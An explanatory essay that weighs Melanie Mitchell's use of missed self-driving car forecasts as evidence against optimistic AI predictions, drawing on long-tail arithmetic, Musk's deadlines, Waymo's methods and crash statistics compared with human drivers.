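# Self-driving cars as Melanie Mitchell's evidence against optimistic AI forecasts

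## The missed dates and the argument Mitchell builds on them

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and monitor the road. In the mid-2010s, newspapers, market analysts and carmakers began predicting when such cars would be common, and many chose 2020. That year passed and the cars were still rare. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) regularly underestimate how hard intelligence is, and she uses the missed self-driving dates as a recent and very public piece of evidence.

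Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems. According to the institute's *New book* (2019), she worked as a doctoral student with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter on a program that makes analogies. Her argument about cars draws mainly on her book for general readers, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and her paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). A 2019 essay for the magazine Aeon covers some of the same material.

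### Level 4 and Level 5

Whether a forecast of "full self-driving" came true depends a good deal on what the forecaster meant by it. Engineers rate driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5 set by the Society of Automotive Engineers. At Level 2, the software steers and brakes, but a human driver must keep watching and remains responsible. A Level 4 car drives with no human driver, but only in set areas or conditions, such as one mapped district or fair weather. A Level 5 car drives itself anywhere and in any conditions a human could manage.

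The gap between Level 4 and Level 5 is larger than one step on the scale suggests. A company that runs Level 4 cars picks the streets and can leave out difficult ones, but a Level 5 car has to handle any road its owner chooses. Futurism's *Full Self Defeating* points out that a robotaxi, a hired car that carries passengers without a driver, needs only Level 4. An owner who wants to sleep through a drive across the country needs something close to Level 5.

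Much of the dispute concerns Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, who said in April 2019 that a million Teslas would soon drive so reliably that nobody in them would need to pay attention. Gizmodo took this to mean Level 5, as did the website The Ringer in a passage that the roboticist Rodney Brooks quoted with approval in *AGI Has Been Delayed*. Tesla sells its system as Full Self-Driving (FSD), but the version in customers' cars is Level 2. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026) noted that people were still debating in June 2026 whether it was "effectively" Level 4.

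### What people promised

Mitchell opens the 2021 paper with a series of predictions. The Guardian predicted in a 2015 headline that from 2020 its readers would become "a permanent backseat driver". Business Insider forecast in 2016 that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020, and Stanford Magazine's *In Two Years, There Could Be 10 Million Self-Driving Cars* (2018) repeated the figure. Musk promised in 2019 that within a year there would be over a million cars with "full self-driving, software...everything". Several carmakers had also named 2020 as their target, and Mitchell cites Nissan and Audi, the latter working with the chipmaker Nvidia.

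Mitchell writes that none of this had come true by mid-2021, despite attempts to "redefine" full self-driving "into existence". For that remark she cites a Car and Driver report that Tesla had told California's vehicle regulator that FSD was not capable of autonomous driving.

Her verdict on the predictions is correct, but the list is rather mixed as evidence about experts, because it includes a headline writer, a market-research service and companies with cars to sell, but no AI researcher. Even the Stanford Magazine article begins with the head of Stanford's automotive research centre betting that no commercially available car would be able to drive from the Las Vegas Strip to the city's downtown without human help by May 2024.

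Musk's record is the longest. *Elon Musk's wildest predictions about the future* (Chirinos, 2022) reports that in 2016 he expected owners to be able to summon their cars from across the country within two years. He has often named regulators as a possible cause of delay, and *Tesla's Self-Driving Cars Are Almost Ready to Pick You Up* (Newcomb, 2019) reported one such caveat. But at Tesla's investor day in April 2019, he separated the technical step from the legal one, according to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. He said the cars would first satisfy Tesla, by the second quarter of 2020, and the company would then persuade the regulators.

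That separation matters for Mitchell's argument because a regulatory delay would not be evidence about AI. Tesla missed the technical date too. Electrek's *Elon Musk admits self-driving is harder than he thought* (2021) reported his concession in July of that year. The most recent revisions came in 2026. In April, Musk guessed a date for customers' cars (Electrek, *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas*, 2026), and in October, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, replaced it with a later one (Lambert, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, 2026).

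| Date | Musk's words | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 | Occasion or report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | End of 2017 | Missed | Interview with Fortune |
| January 2016 | "summon your car from across the country" | January 2018 | Missed | Chirinos |
| April 2017 | California to New York with "no controls touched at any point" | December 2017 | Missed | TED conference |
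| February 2019 | "feature complete — full self-driving — this year" | End of 2019 | Missed | ARK Invest podcast; Newcomb |
| April 2019 | "next year for sure, we will have over a million robo taxis" | 2020 | Missed; a small service began in June 2025 | Tesla investor day; Inverse |
| July 2020 | "basic functionality for level five autonomy complete this year" | End of 2020 | Missed | AI conference in Shanghai |
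| January 2021 | "highly confident the car will drive itself", more reliably than a human | End of 2021 | Missed | Tesla earnings call |
| July 2023 | "maybe what you would call four or five" | End of 2023 | Missed | AI conference in Shanghai |
| January 2025 | "unsupervised Full Self-Driving as a paid service in Austin" | June 2025 | Began on 22 June, with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat | Tesla earnings call |
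| July 2025 | Driverless ride-hailing for "probably half the population of the U.S." | End of 2025 | Missed | Tesla earnings call |
| January 2026 | Autonomous cars in "between a quarter and half of the United States" | End of 2026 | Parts of some cities in Texas and Florida | Tesla earnings call |
| April 2026 | "I'm just guessing here, but probably in the fourth quarter" (customers' cars) | End of 2026 | Tesla now says second quarter of 2027 | Tesla earnings call; Electrek |

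Mitchell's argument depends on Musk's deadlines slipping, which they do, but his promises also shrink. Up to 2020 he was describing drives across a continent and using the words "level five." By 2025 he was promising a paid service in one city. BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) reports that a year into that service, Tesla had reached only a handful of other cities. Under the October 2026 plan, Lambert explains, owners would add their cars to Tesla's managed fleet, and the cars would drive unsupervised only where its robotaxis already operate. That is a Level 4 promise, and Tesla could keep it on schedule without delivering what Musk described in 2016. Someone who only ever expected Level 4 could look at Austin and conclude that the technology did arrive, though years late and on a small scale.

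Tesla investors sued over Musk's statements, but a US judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism. Such statements from a salesman are poor evidence of what careful forecasters believed, so Mitchell's argument needs evidence beyond Musk's predictions.

### Springs and winters

Mitchell draws on the history of the field. Researchers call a period of bold predictions and plentiful money an "AI spring", and a period when confidence and funding collapse an "AI winter". In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, declared that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the 1970s, Britain and the United States cut funding sharply after damning government reviews in both countries.

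A second spring began in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by human specialists. These programs were brittle, meaning they made unpredictable errors in situations their builders had not foreseen. Mitchell thinks this happened because the specialists relied on knowledge they did not know they had, and so never put it into the rules. She sees the same weakness in deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, in which a many-layered network learns from data. Such a network can learn shortcuts, which are statistical associations that give the right answer on the training data for the wrong reason, and it then makes errors when the situation changes. She wrote in 2021 that it was still a matter of debate whether more layers and more data would fix this.

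Directly after the failed predictions for 2020, Mitchell quotes the AI researcher Drew McDermott imagining that funding "collapses miserably as autonomous vehicles fail to roll". She reveals only after the quotation that he was speaking in 1984. An AI winter began about five years later. In 2006 John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", looked back over half a century and said that "AI was harder than we thought", a remark Mitchell echoes in her title.

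The parallel with 1984 is imperfect. McDermott feared that the vehicles would fail and the whole field would then lose its funding. The promised cars failed to appear in 2020, yet Mitchell describes mid-2021 as a time of considerable optimism about new methods. The history is good evidence that AI researchers have overpromised before, but weaker evidence that trouble with cars predicts trouble elsewhere.

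### Four fallacies

To explain why the overpromising recurs, Mitchell names four mistakes in how people think about intelligence.

One mistake Mitchell describes is assuming that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any impressive program is a step towards general intelligence. She cites the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

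The mistake most relevant to driving is to assume that the tasks people find easy or hard are also easy or hard for machines. Mitchell relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people, such as seeing and moving, is often hard for machines, and the reverse. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that getting a computer to play draughts like an adult was comparatively easy, while giving it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. He attributed this to evolution. The parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement hold what he called "a billion years of experience" of the world, and deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent layer on top.

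Mitchell uses this to explain why forecasts go wrong. People judge how hard a task is by how much effort it seems to take, but they notice the effort of conscious reasoning and not the complicated unconscious work of perception. A forecaster who relies on his own experience will therefore think that walking down a crowded pavement is easy and playing the board game Go is hard, though the reverse may be true for a machine. Her example of an expert who made this mistake is Andrew Ng, a prominent deep-learning researcher, who suggested in 2016 that AI could soon automate almost any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second.

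Mitchell does not apply Ng's rule to cars, but by that rule driving should have been automated quickly. Most of what a driver does takes less than a second, such as noticing that a child is about to run or that the van ahead is parked rather than waiting at the lights. The paradox explains a missed deadline well enough afterwards, but it would have been little help in setting a better one, because it does not measure how much harder a task is for a machine than it feels to a person. Mitchell lists how to assess a domain's difficulty for AI as an open question.

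Another fallacy Mitchell describes, the "wishful mnemonic", takes its name from a 1976 critique by McDermott. He complained that a programmer who names a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" assumes what still needs to be proved. He suggested naming it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone is still convinced that it understands. Mitchell extends the complaint to tests with names like "reading comprehension". She does not list "Full Self-Driving" as a wishful mnemonic, though it is a clear example.

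The last fallacy is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain, so that enough computing power with the right software would suffice. Mitchell disputes this by citing research suggesting that human thought depends on the body, the emotions and social life. Self-driving cars are an awkward case for her argument because they have bodies of a kind. She acknowledges this in one sentence, adding that their physical interactions with the world are so far quite limited.

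### The argument, step by step

The following list is a reconstruction that combines what Mitchell says in the book and the paper. Neither contains the list itself.

1. Confident forecasts of self-driving cars failed.
2. They failed because of the long tail, the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter.
3. Handling the long tail takes common sense, which machines lack.
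4. The same lack of common sense stands between present AI and general AI.

Therefore forecasts that general AI will arrive soon are overconfident.

Mitchell describes the failed forecasts at the start of the 2021 paper. The long tail comes from the book, and the phrase never appears in the paper, where she writes about brittleness in general and does not say why self-driving cars were late.

Common sense comes up in both texts. Mitchell uses the term to mean a broad knowledge of objects, causes and people, and the ability to apply that knowledge to new situations. In 2021 she wrote that no one yet knew how to capture common sense in machines. *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of her book, attributes much the same view to her and adds that she considers a good deal of this knowledge subconscious. In the paper, she extends her argument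 from cars to general AI by relying on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, Stuart's brother, who held that common sense had always been the unexpected obstacle in the supposed progress toward general intelligence.

The conclusion is vague about what counts as "soon". In the surveys Mitchell cites, AI researchers put a 50 percent chance on human-level AI by some point between 2040 and 2060. She also quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, as expecting superintelligent AI within his children's lifetime. Her slides for a January 2022 talk, also titled *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, included Russell's explanation that he meant around eighty years. Her charge of overconfidence therefore applied even to people who expected AI to take decades, and a reader who accepts all four premises still can't tell how many years to add to the forecasts.

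Mitchell's longer argument contains a shorter one, that forecasters were badly wrong about cars, so their other forecasts should be trusted less. This reasoning needs no theory of why the cars were late, and it would hold even if Mitchell is wrong about the cause. It is also much weaker, since it depends on the same people, or at least the same habits of thought, being behind both sets of forecasts. The claim that driving and general AI share an obstacle would justify much more doubt, but only if the long tail really caused the delay and common sense is the only way to handle it. If engineers can handle the long tail in some other way, such as by using more data or choosing streets carefully, cars can succeed without any progress on common sense.

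## What the long tail is and whether more data can cover it

In her 2019 book, Mitchell presents the long tail as a problem of scale. Athenarium's *Seas of ones and zeroes*, a reader's essay on the book, summarises her argument that developers cannot prepare a car for every conceivable situation because no controlled test has the variety of real streets. One driver may never see a particular unusual situation, but with millions of self-driving cars on the road, some car will encounter it.

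Mitchell's examples of unusual situations are mostly everyday ones. In her Aeon essay, which The Next Web republished as *Snowmen can't walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* (2021), a driver rounds a curve and finds something in the road. The driver would go over a torn paper bag, a lost shoe or a tumbleweed, swerve around broken glass, and stop for a dog, but would keep driving towards a flock of pigeons, since the birds will fly away. A driver may plough through a heap of snow but steer around a snowman. The driver has to know what the object is and what it will do next, because size and shape aren't enough to decide.

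In a podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense*, Mitchell said that a computer has no way of knowing that a snowman beside the road is not alive, or whether a dog is on a leash. Self-driving cars therefore braked for things no person would treat as obstacles. According to the essay, the most common accident involving these cars was a human driver rear-ending one.

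Mitchell draws a hedged but testable claim from such cases. She writes that missing common sense "will likely be the major obstacle" to the wide deployment of fully autonomous cars, and that more training data or explicit rules for unusual situations probably won't remove that obstacle. She was more guarded in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (2020), which, like her 2021 paper, left open whether more data would be enough.

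### The arithmetic of rare situations

Suppose that situation i, say a snowman in the road, turns up at an average rate of pᵢ per mile, independently of everything else. The chance that a fleet drives n miles without meeting it is exp(−n·pᵢ). Multiplying that chance by pᵢ and adding up over all kinds of situation gives the rate at which the fleet still meets kinds it has never seen:

U(n) = Σ pᵢ · exp(−n·pᵢ)

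Once n is large, U(n) stays high only if there are a great many very rare situations. Each of these adds little to U(n) by itself, and common situations add almost nothing because the fleet has almost certainly met them already.

In a hypothetical example, a million kinds of odd situation each occur once per billion miles on average, so a fleet meets one every 1,000 miles. After 200 million miles, about what the robotaxi company Waymo had driven without a human driver by August 2026, 82% of the kinds are still unseen, and the fleet meets a new one about every 1,200 miles. After 10 billion miles, only about 45 kinds are still unseen, and the fleet meets a new one about every 22 million miles.

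Real oddities are surely not all equally rare. Suppose instead that the i-th most common kind occurs at a rate proportional to i^(−a), with a greater than 1. After n miles, the fleet has encountered most of the kinds that occur more than once every n miles, and the number of those kinds grows as n^(1/a). U(n) is then roughly the combined rate of all the rarer kinds, which shrinks as n^(−(1−1/a)). With a = 2, U(n) falls as 1/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many miles. With a = 1.2, the same cut takes a million times as many.

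The table compares the two cases, assuming a total of one oddity per 1,000 miles in each. The figures are illustrative, not estimates for real roads.

| Miles driven | Miles between new kinds, all equally rare | Miles between new kinds, rates falling as i^(−2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 46,000 |
| 200 million | 1,200 | 650,000 |
| 1 billion | 2,700 | 1.4 million |
| 10 billion | 22 million | 4.6 million |
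| 100 billion | Practically never | 14 million |

Whether more data can cover the long tail depends on how often each kind of unusual situation occurs. If all kinds are equally rare, data looks nearly useless for the first billion miles and then solves the problem almost completely. If the rates fall gradually from one kind to the next, early progress is quick and later progress is very slow. A general argument that the world is messy isn't enough to establish how the rates are distributed.

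Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, made a similar comparison in a 2018 talk. Koopman (2018) imagined a car that meets an unsafe surprise every million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing will turn up each one about ten times, and with luck the engineers will fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, the same testing will turn up 1% of them, and fixing those only lengthens the interval between surprises to 1.01 million miles. In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he concluded that such a tail could defeat any simple process of driving, failing and fixing.

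The formula also assumes that someone can define what counts as one kind of situation. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman argues that many edge cases are new combinations of ordinary things. His example is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. The training data surely contains people, poles and stop signs, so a count of familiar objects would miss the problem. Mitchell describes a similar case in *Science*, in which a Tesla kept braking at one spot because a billboard there showed a sheriff holding up a stop sign.

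U(n) also weighs every new situation equally, whether it causes a minute's delay or a death. The AI researcher Hector Levesque shows why the size of the harm matters in a book excerpt that the magazine Nautilus published as *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017). He imagines a trillion numbers, nearly all tiny, except for a thousand enormous ones that pull the average up to 100,000. Someone who samples a billion of them sees the average settle at about 10,000, but the next draw can multiply it by ten. If the numbers were yearly deaths under a new technology meant to eliminate a problem that kills 36,000 people a year, the technology would seem to save lives based on the sample, but would actually kill more people on average than the problem did.

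Levesque's example is a good warning against trusting a clean record too early, but it fits cars imperfectly. One car's error can hurt only the people near it, so the worst single event is far smaller than in the example. A closer parallel is an event that causes errors across a whole fleet at once, which is why Koopman urges companies to plan for power cuts, hurricanes and earthquakes.

### Meeting something new and failing at it

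A car can sometimes handle a new situation correctly. If q is the chance that it fails in a new situation, then new situations cause failures at a rate of U(n)·q. More driving reduces U(n). Mitchell's claim about common sense is about q, because she expects a system without common sense to keep failing in new situations however much it has driven.

She had evidence from outside driving that q was high for the neural networks of the time, which could fail after changes that would hardly confuse a child. She told Carroll about a program that had learned to play the video game Breakout at a superhuman level but could not play at all after researchers moved its paddle up by two pixels. In another experiment, a network that had learned to recognise fire engines misclassified them when researchers edited the pictures to put the engines upside down or in the sky.

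Lowering q can reduce the failure rate as much as a large amount of extra driving would. In the example with equally rare kinds, a fleet with 200 million miles that fails in one of every 1,000 new situations has a failure every 1.2 million miles. A fleet that fails in every new situation would need about 7 billion miles to match that rate. If rates instead fall as i^(−2), the second fleet would need a million times as much driving as the first.

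Human common sense is one way to lower q, but a car can also slow or stop when it is unsure, or call a person for advice. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, gave the example of a parade in a 2016 interview that he quotes in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*. People who come across a parade may know little about parades, but they see a crowd and decide to wait. He doubted that a car would manage this, since a mass of people might not match its files on individual people. But a car could do the same without understanding parades if it detected that something large and unfamiliar was in the way and stopped.

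Stopping can itself be dangerous, as the rear-end collisions in Mitchell's essay suggest. Marcus wrote his piece in August 2023, days after California let two companies run driverless cars around the clock in San Francisco. By then, one car had got stuck in wet concrete and ten more had stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their control centre. He concluded that "there's always something new". That is true of any heavy tail, since U(n) never reaches zero, but it doesn't show whether new situations arise every thousand miles or every ten million. Marcus also conceded that snow and rain caused the cars fewer problems than they had in 2016.

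A car can only stop or ask for help if it detects that it can't handle a situation, and Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in just these situations. He once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed because something looked odd, though he didn't know what. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash too thin for him to see. If he had driven between them, he would have caught the leash. For a car, reliably detecting that something is wrong might be more useful than correctly understanding how dogs behave.

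In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, Brooks drew his examples from the narrow one-way streets around his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a single stopped vehicle blocks the road. Whether to sound the horn depends on who has stopped. A gentle toot will move a driver who is texting, but it won't move a delivery van, and it is unkind to someone helping a frail person out of a car. One morning roadworks closed the only street he could legally turn into, so he had to drive the wrong way down a one-way street. He suspected that people would end up wanting cars as intelligent as a human to handle such situations properly.

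Most of Brooks's cases would delay a cautious car or annoy people rather than cause a crash. A reader called Brad commented under the essay that developers were already simulating thousands of variants of every strange event, and that a stuck car could call a control centre. He thought failures only had to become rare enough, because people also fail in strange situations and society still lets them drive. Brooks agreed that solutions would come but disagreed about the pace. He expected driverless cars to take at least a decade to gain even a partial share of the roads. His argument from edge cases is therefore about timing, and it doesn't depend on the claim that machines must first acquire common sense.

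U(n)·q counts only failures in new situations, which assumes that one encounter is enough to teach the fleet. But more data can fail even on a common situation that everyone has identified, such as a stopped school bus. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,000 vehicles and updated their software because the cars had been illegally passing stopped school buses. Education Week (2026) reported that cameras on buses in Austin, Texas, kept recording violations afterwards. Koopman speculates that end-to-end systems, in which one neural network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, make unwanted behavior hard to train away.

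### How developers attack the problem in 2026

Simulation is the most direct way to reduce U(n). If engineers run m simulated miles in which situation i occurs at a rate of sᵢ, its term in the sum becomes pᵢ·exp(−n·pᵢ − m·sᵢ), provided the car learns as much from a simulated encounter as from a real one. Engineers can set sᵢ as high as they like, so an event that happens once per billion real miles can happen daily in simulation. But if a situation never comes up in the simulator, sᵢ is zero and the simulated miles don't reduce its term.

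Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, describes how the company addresses the long tail. Waymo uses closed-loop simulation, in which other vehicles react to the simulated car, because vehicles in replayed traffic carry on regardless of what it does. Engineers can then test what happens after the car swerves away from someone cutting across three lanes. A separate AI system called the Critic looks for poor driving in millions of road miles each week and in tens of billions of simulated ones. Engineers use what it finds to retrain the models, then check the result in simulation. Waymo says this cycle lets it address the long tail systematically, but also that nobody can find every edge case on the road.

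To lower q, developers train models on data from far outside driving. Snowmen are rare on roads but common in photographs and children's stories, so a model that has learned from a large share of the internet has been trained on thousands of them before it ever drives. The long tail that matters in Mitchell's examples is now the set of situations that are rare in everything people have written or photographed, which is smaller than the set of situations that are rare in driving logs.

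Waymo uses a vision-language model, a system trained on images and text together, which it built with Google's Gemini. Waymo gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at the scene of a collision, a case Brooks had also raised. The model interprets the gestures in context and passes hints to the driving system. It is too slow to control the car and its spatial reasoning is too poor, so a faster system that combines the sensor readings steers and brakes. A validation layer checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it.

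Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that better AI is no shortcut to safe driverless cars. *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports that he was responding to rivals such as Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, which rely on end-to-end networks. He said that even the largest models still hallucinate, or make confident errors, and that a car cannot start over after an error the way a person can refresh a web page. Axios notes that this view serves the interests of Waymo, which has a head start of more than 15 years, and that rapid progress in AI could still prove him wrong.

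Thirumalai's remark supports Mitchell less than it seems to. He wants several kinds of sensor, detailed maps, independent checks and long experience without a driver, but he does not list common sense. Much of Waymo's method consists of more data and explicit rules, the two remedies Mitchell thought were probably inadequate. However, Waymo also found a use for a model with broad knowledge of the world, which is roughly what she said the cars lacked.

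Whether a vision-language model has common sense depends on which part of Mitchell's essay one applies. She defines common sense as broad knowledge flexibly applied, which doesn't rule out such a model. Later in the essay, she doubts that encyclopedias, training videos or virtual environments offer any shortcut to common sense. She argues that an agent needs the right innate knowledge and a chance to grow up actively in the world. A model that reads the officer's gestures correctly satisfies her definition in that instance, even though it didn't grow up that way.

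For driving, the definition is what matters, because other road users care what the car does, not how it learned to do it. If these models handle new situations well, either machines have acquired some common sense from data or driving doesn't require it. Either would count against Mitchell's claim. Her views have shifted somewhat. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she said that she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could take AI as far as it has, and that she no longer knows how to talk about transfer to new domains when a model has been trained on everything.

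It is still unclear how much the model's hints help, because Waymo's post gives no figures for how often they prevent a mistake. Koopman is unconvinced. He thinks that machine learning has no common sense and imitates it unevenly, and that robotaxi companies rely on staff to supply it when a car can't work out how to handle a situation and calls them.

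## What robotaxis in service show

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has carried passengers with nobody at the wheel since 2020, at first only around Phoenix, Arizona. It grew slowly until August 2023, when California let it sell driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025. By February 2026, it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week with 3,000 cars.

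General Motors' subsidiary Cruise won the same permission in San Francisco. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, saying the company had misrepresented footage of the crash. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

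Waymo kept adding cities in 2026. It opened in Dallas and Houston in February, and its blog listed more than ten cities by early July. Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 in September, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Bloomberg's city-by-city count, reproduced in Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026), adds up to at least 3,800 cars and roughly 1,600 square miles. Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles in late October, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). The combined area is about 0.05% of the country's land, though a far larger share of its people live there.

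Waymo stopped using motorways for more than two months in 2026 and returned to them gradually from the end of July. None of the cities in the March 2026 edition of Waymo's safety comparison gets much snow, so the company's record there doesn't show how safely its cars drive in Denver's winters. Waymo has also announced plans for London, Munich and Singapore.

Tesla has far less experience without supervision. Musk announced in January 2026 that the safety monitors were leaving its Austin cars, but tracking data first suggested in August that the whole Austin fleet was driving without them (Bonk, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, 2026). On 3 September Tesla announced a total of one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026). The same day it sent out dozens of Cybercabs, which have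 no steering wheel or pedals (San Angelo LIVE!, *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin*, 2026).

A million miles is too few to judge a fleet's safety. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a crash that seriously injures someone about once every five million miles, so an equally safe fleet would probably have had none after one million. Waymo is the only US company with enough driverless miles for a useful comparison with human drivers.

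### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo reported more than 200 million driverless miles in an August blog post, but its safety page lists 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. The company counts its own crashes from the reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same counties, limited to passenger vehicles on roads other than motorways. It weights the human rate towards the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Company researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal when the driverless total was 56.7 million miles.

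The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance, regardless of who was at fault. The ranges account for chance in Waymo's counts, some of which are very small, but not for uncertainty in the human rate.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury, vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
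| Injury, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |
| Injury, vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Serious injury or death, all types | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Overall, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Without the correction for unreported human crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%.

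The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of automated cars and human drivers in July 2026. Its researchers reviewed 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and judged which ones a person would normally have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. That rate is 68% below the human rate in the same places, though with 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between roughly 59% and 75%.

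The IIHS result varies by city. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports crash reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, and suggests that inconsistent reporting to the police may explain some of the difference. The headline of AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* indicates that the advantage did not hold in Texas. Eric Teoh, who wrote the study, said that "they have lower crash rates than humans in the areas they operate", in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

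Robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers their injury figures because nobody is inside to be hurt. In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the third quarter of 2026 carried no passenger, as Hubbard reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the effect on crash severity using federal crash reports from all operators. People were hurt in 66% of the crashes with human drivers and 28% of the driverless crashes, but in 44% of the driverless crashes with someone aboard. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag crashes are also down 82%. This is a good reply, and it suggests that empty cars exaggerate the reduction in injuries but don't account for most of it.

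The choice of benchmark matters more to Mitchell's argument than the absence of a driver. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including those who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. It says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A car can beat the average by always paying attention, even if it lacks common sense. The crash statistics show that Waymo's cars are reliable in ordinary traffic, but a fleet could achieve most of the same reduction in crashes while understanding unusual situations much less well than a person does.

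The data bear on Mitchell's point about needless braking and rear-end collisions. *Rise of the machines*, the full IIHS study, puts Waymo's rate of being rear-ended 40% below that of human drivers. If Waymo's cars still brake needlessly, they don't do it often enough to be rear-ended more than people are. Front-to-rear crashes still make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, mainly because other kinds have fallen so far. Jang found that in the more serious front-to-rear crashes, the driverless car was about eight times as likely to be hit as to hit the other vehicle.

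### Why deaths are harder to compare

According to Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024. If a fleet had that same rate r, the chance of driving n miles without a death would be exp(−rn), which falls to 5% when n reaches 3/r, or about 250 million miles. A fleet with no deaths over that distance would therefore have a lower rate with 95% confidence. If it had one death, the distance needed would be about 400 million miles.

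Waymo has driven 271 million miles, but it doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it says it has too few miles where it operates. The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark because it includes rural roads and motorways, where people drive faster. If the right rate for city streets were half as high, the required mileage would double. The national rate is based on people killed, whereas Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes, so a two-car collision that kills one person involves one death but two vehicles. Waymo's category of "serious injury or worse" includes deaths, but three crashes are too few to show how the fleet compares on deaths alone.

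This gap should close fairly soon. Waymo's cars added about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026 in the four cities that it covered at the end of 2025.

### Rare situations or ordinary ones handled badly

If the long tail were the main remaining difficulty, one would expect the known failures to involve strange situations. Most of them don't.

The stopped school buses are the clearest case. Buses stop for children every school day, and every learner driver has to know not to pass them. Defant writes that NHTSA investigated Waymo after its cars passed stopped buses in Austin and Atlanta, and that the company found its software could make a car slow down or stop and then drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The December 2025 recall didn't stop the violations. Koopman cites a WIRED report that a school district's attempt to help train the cars didn't work either.

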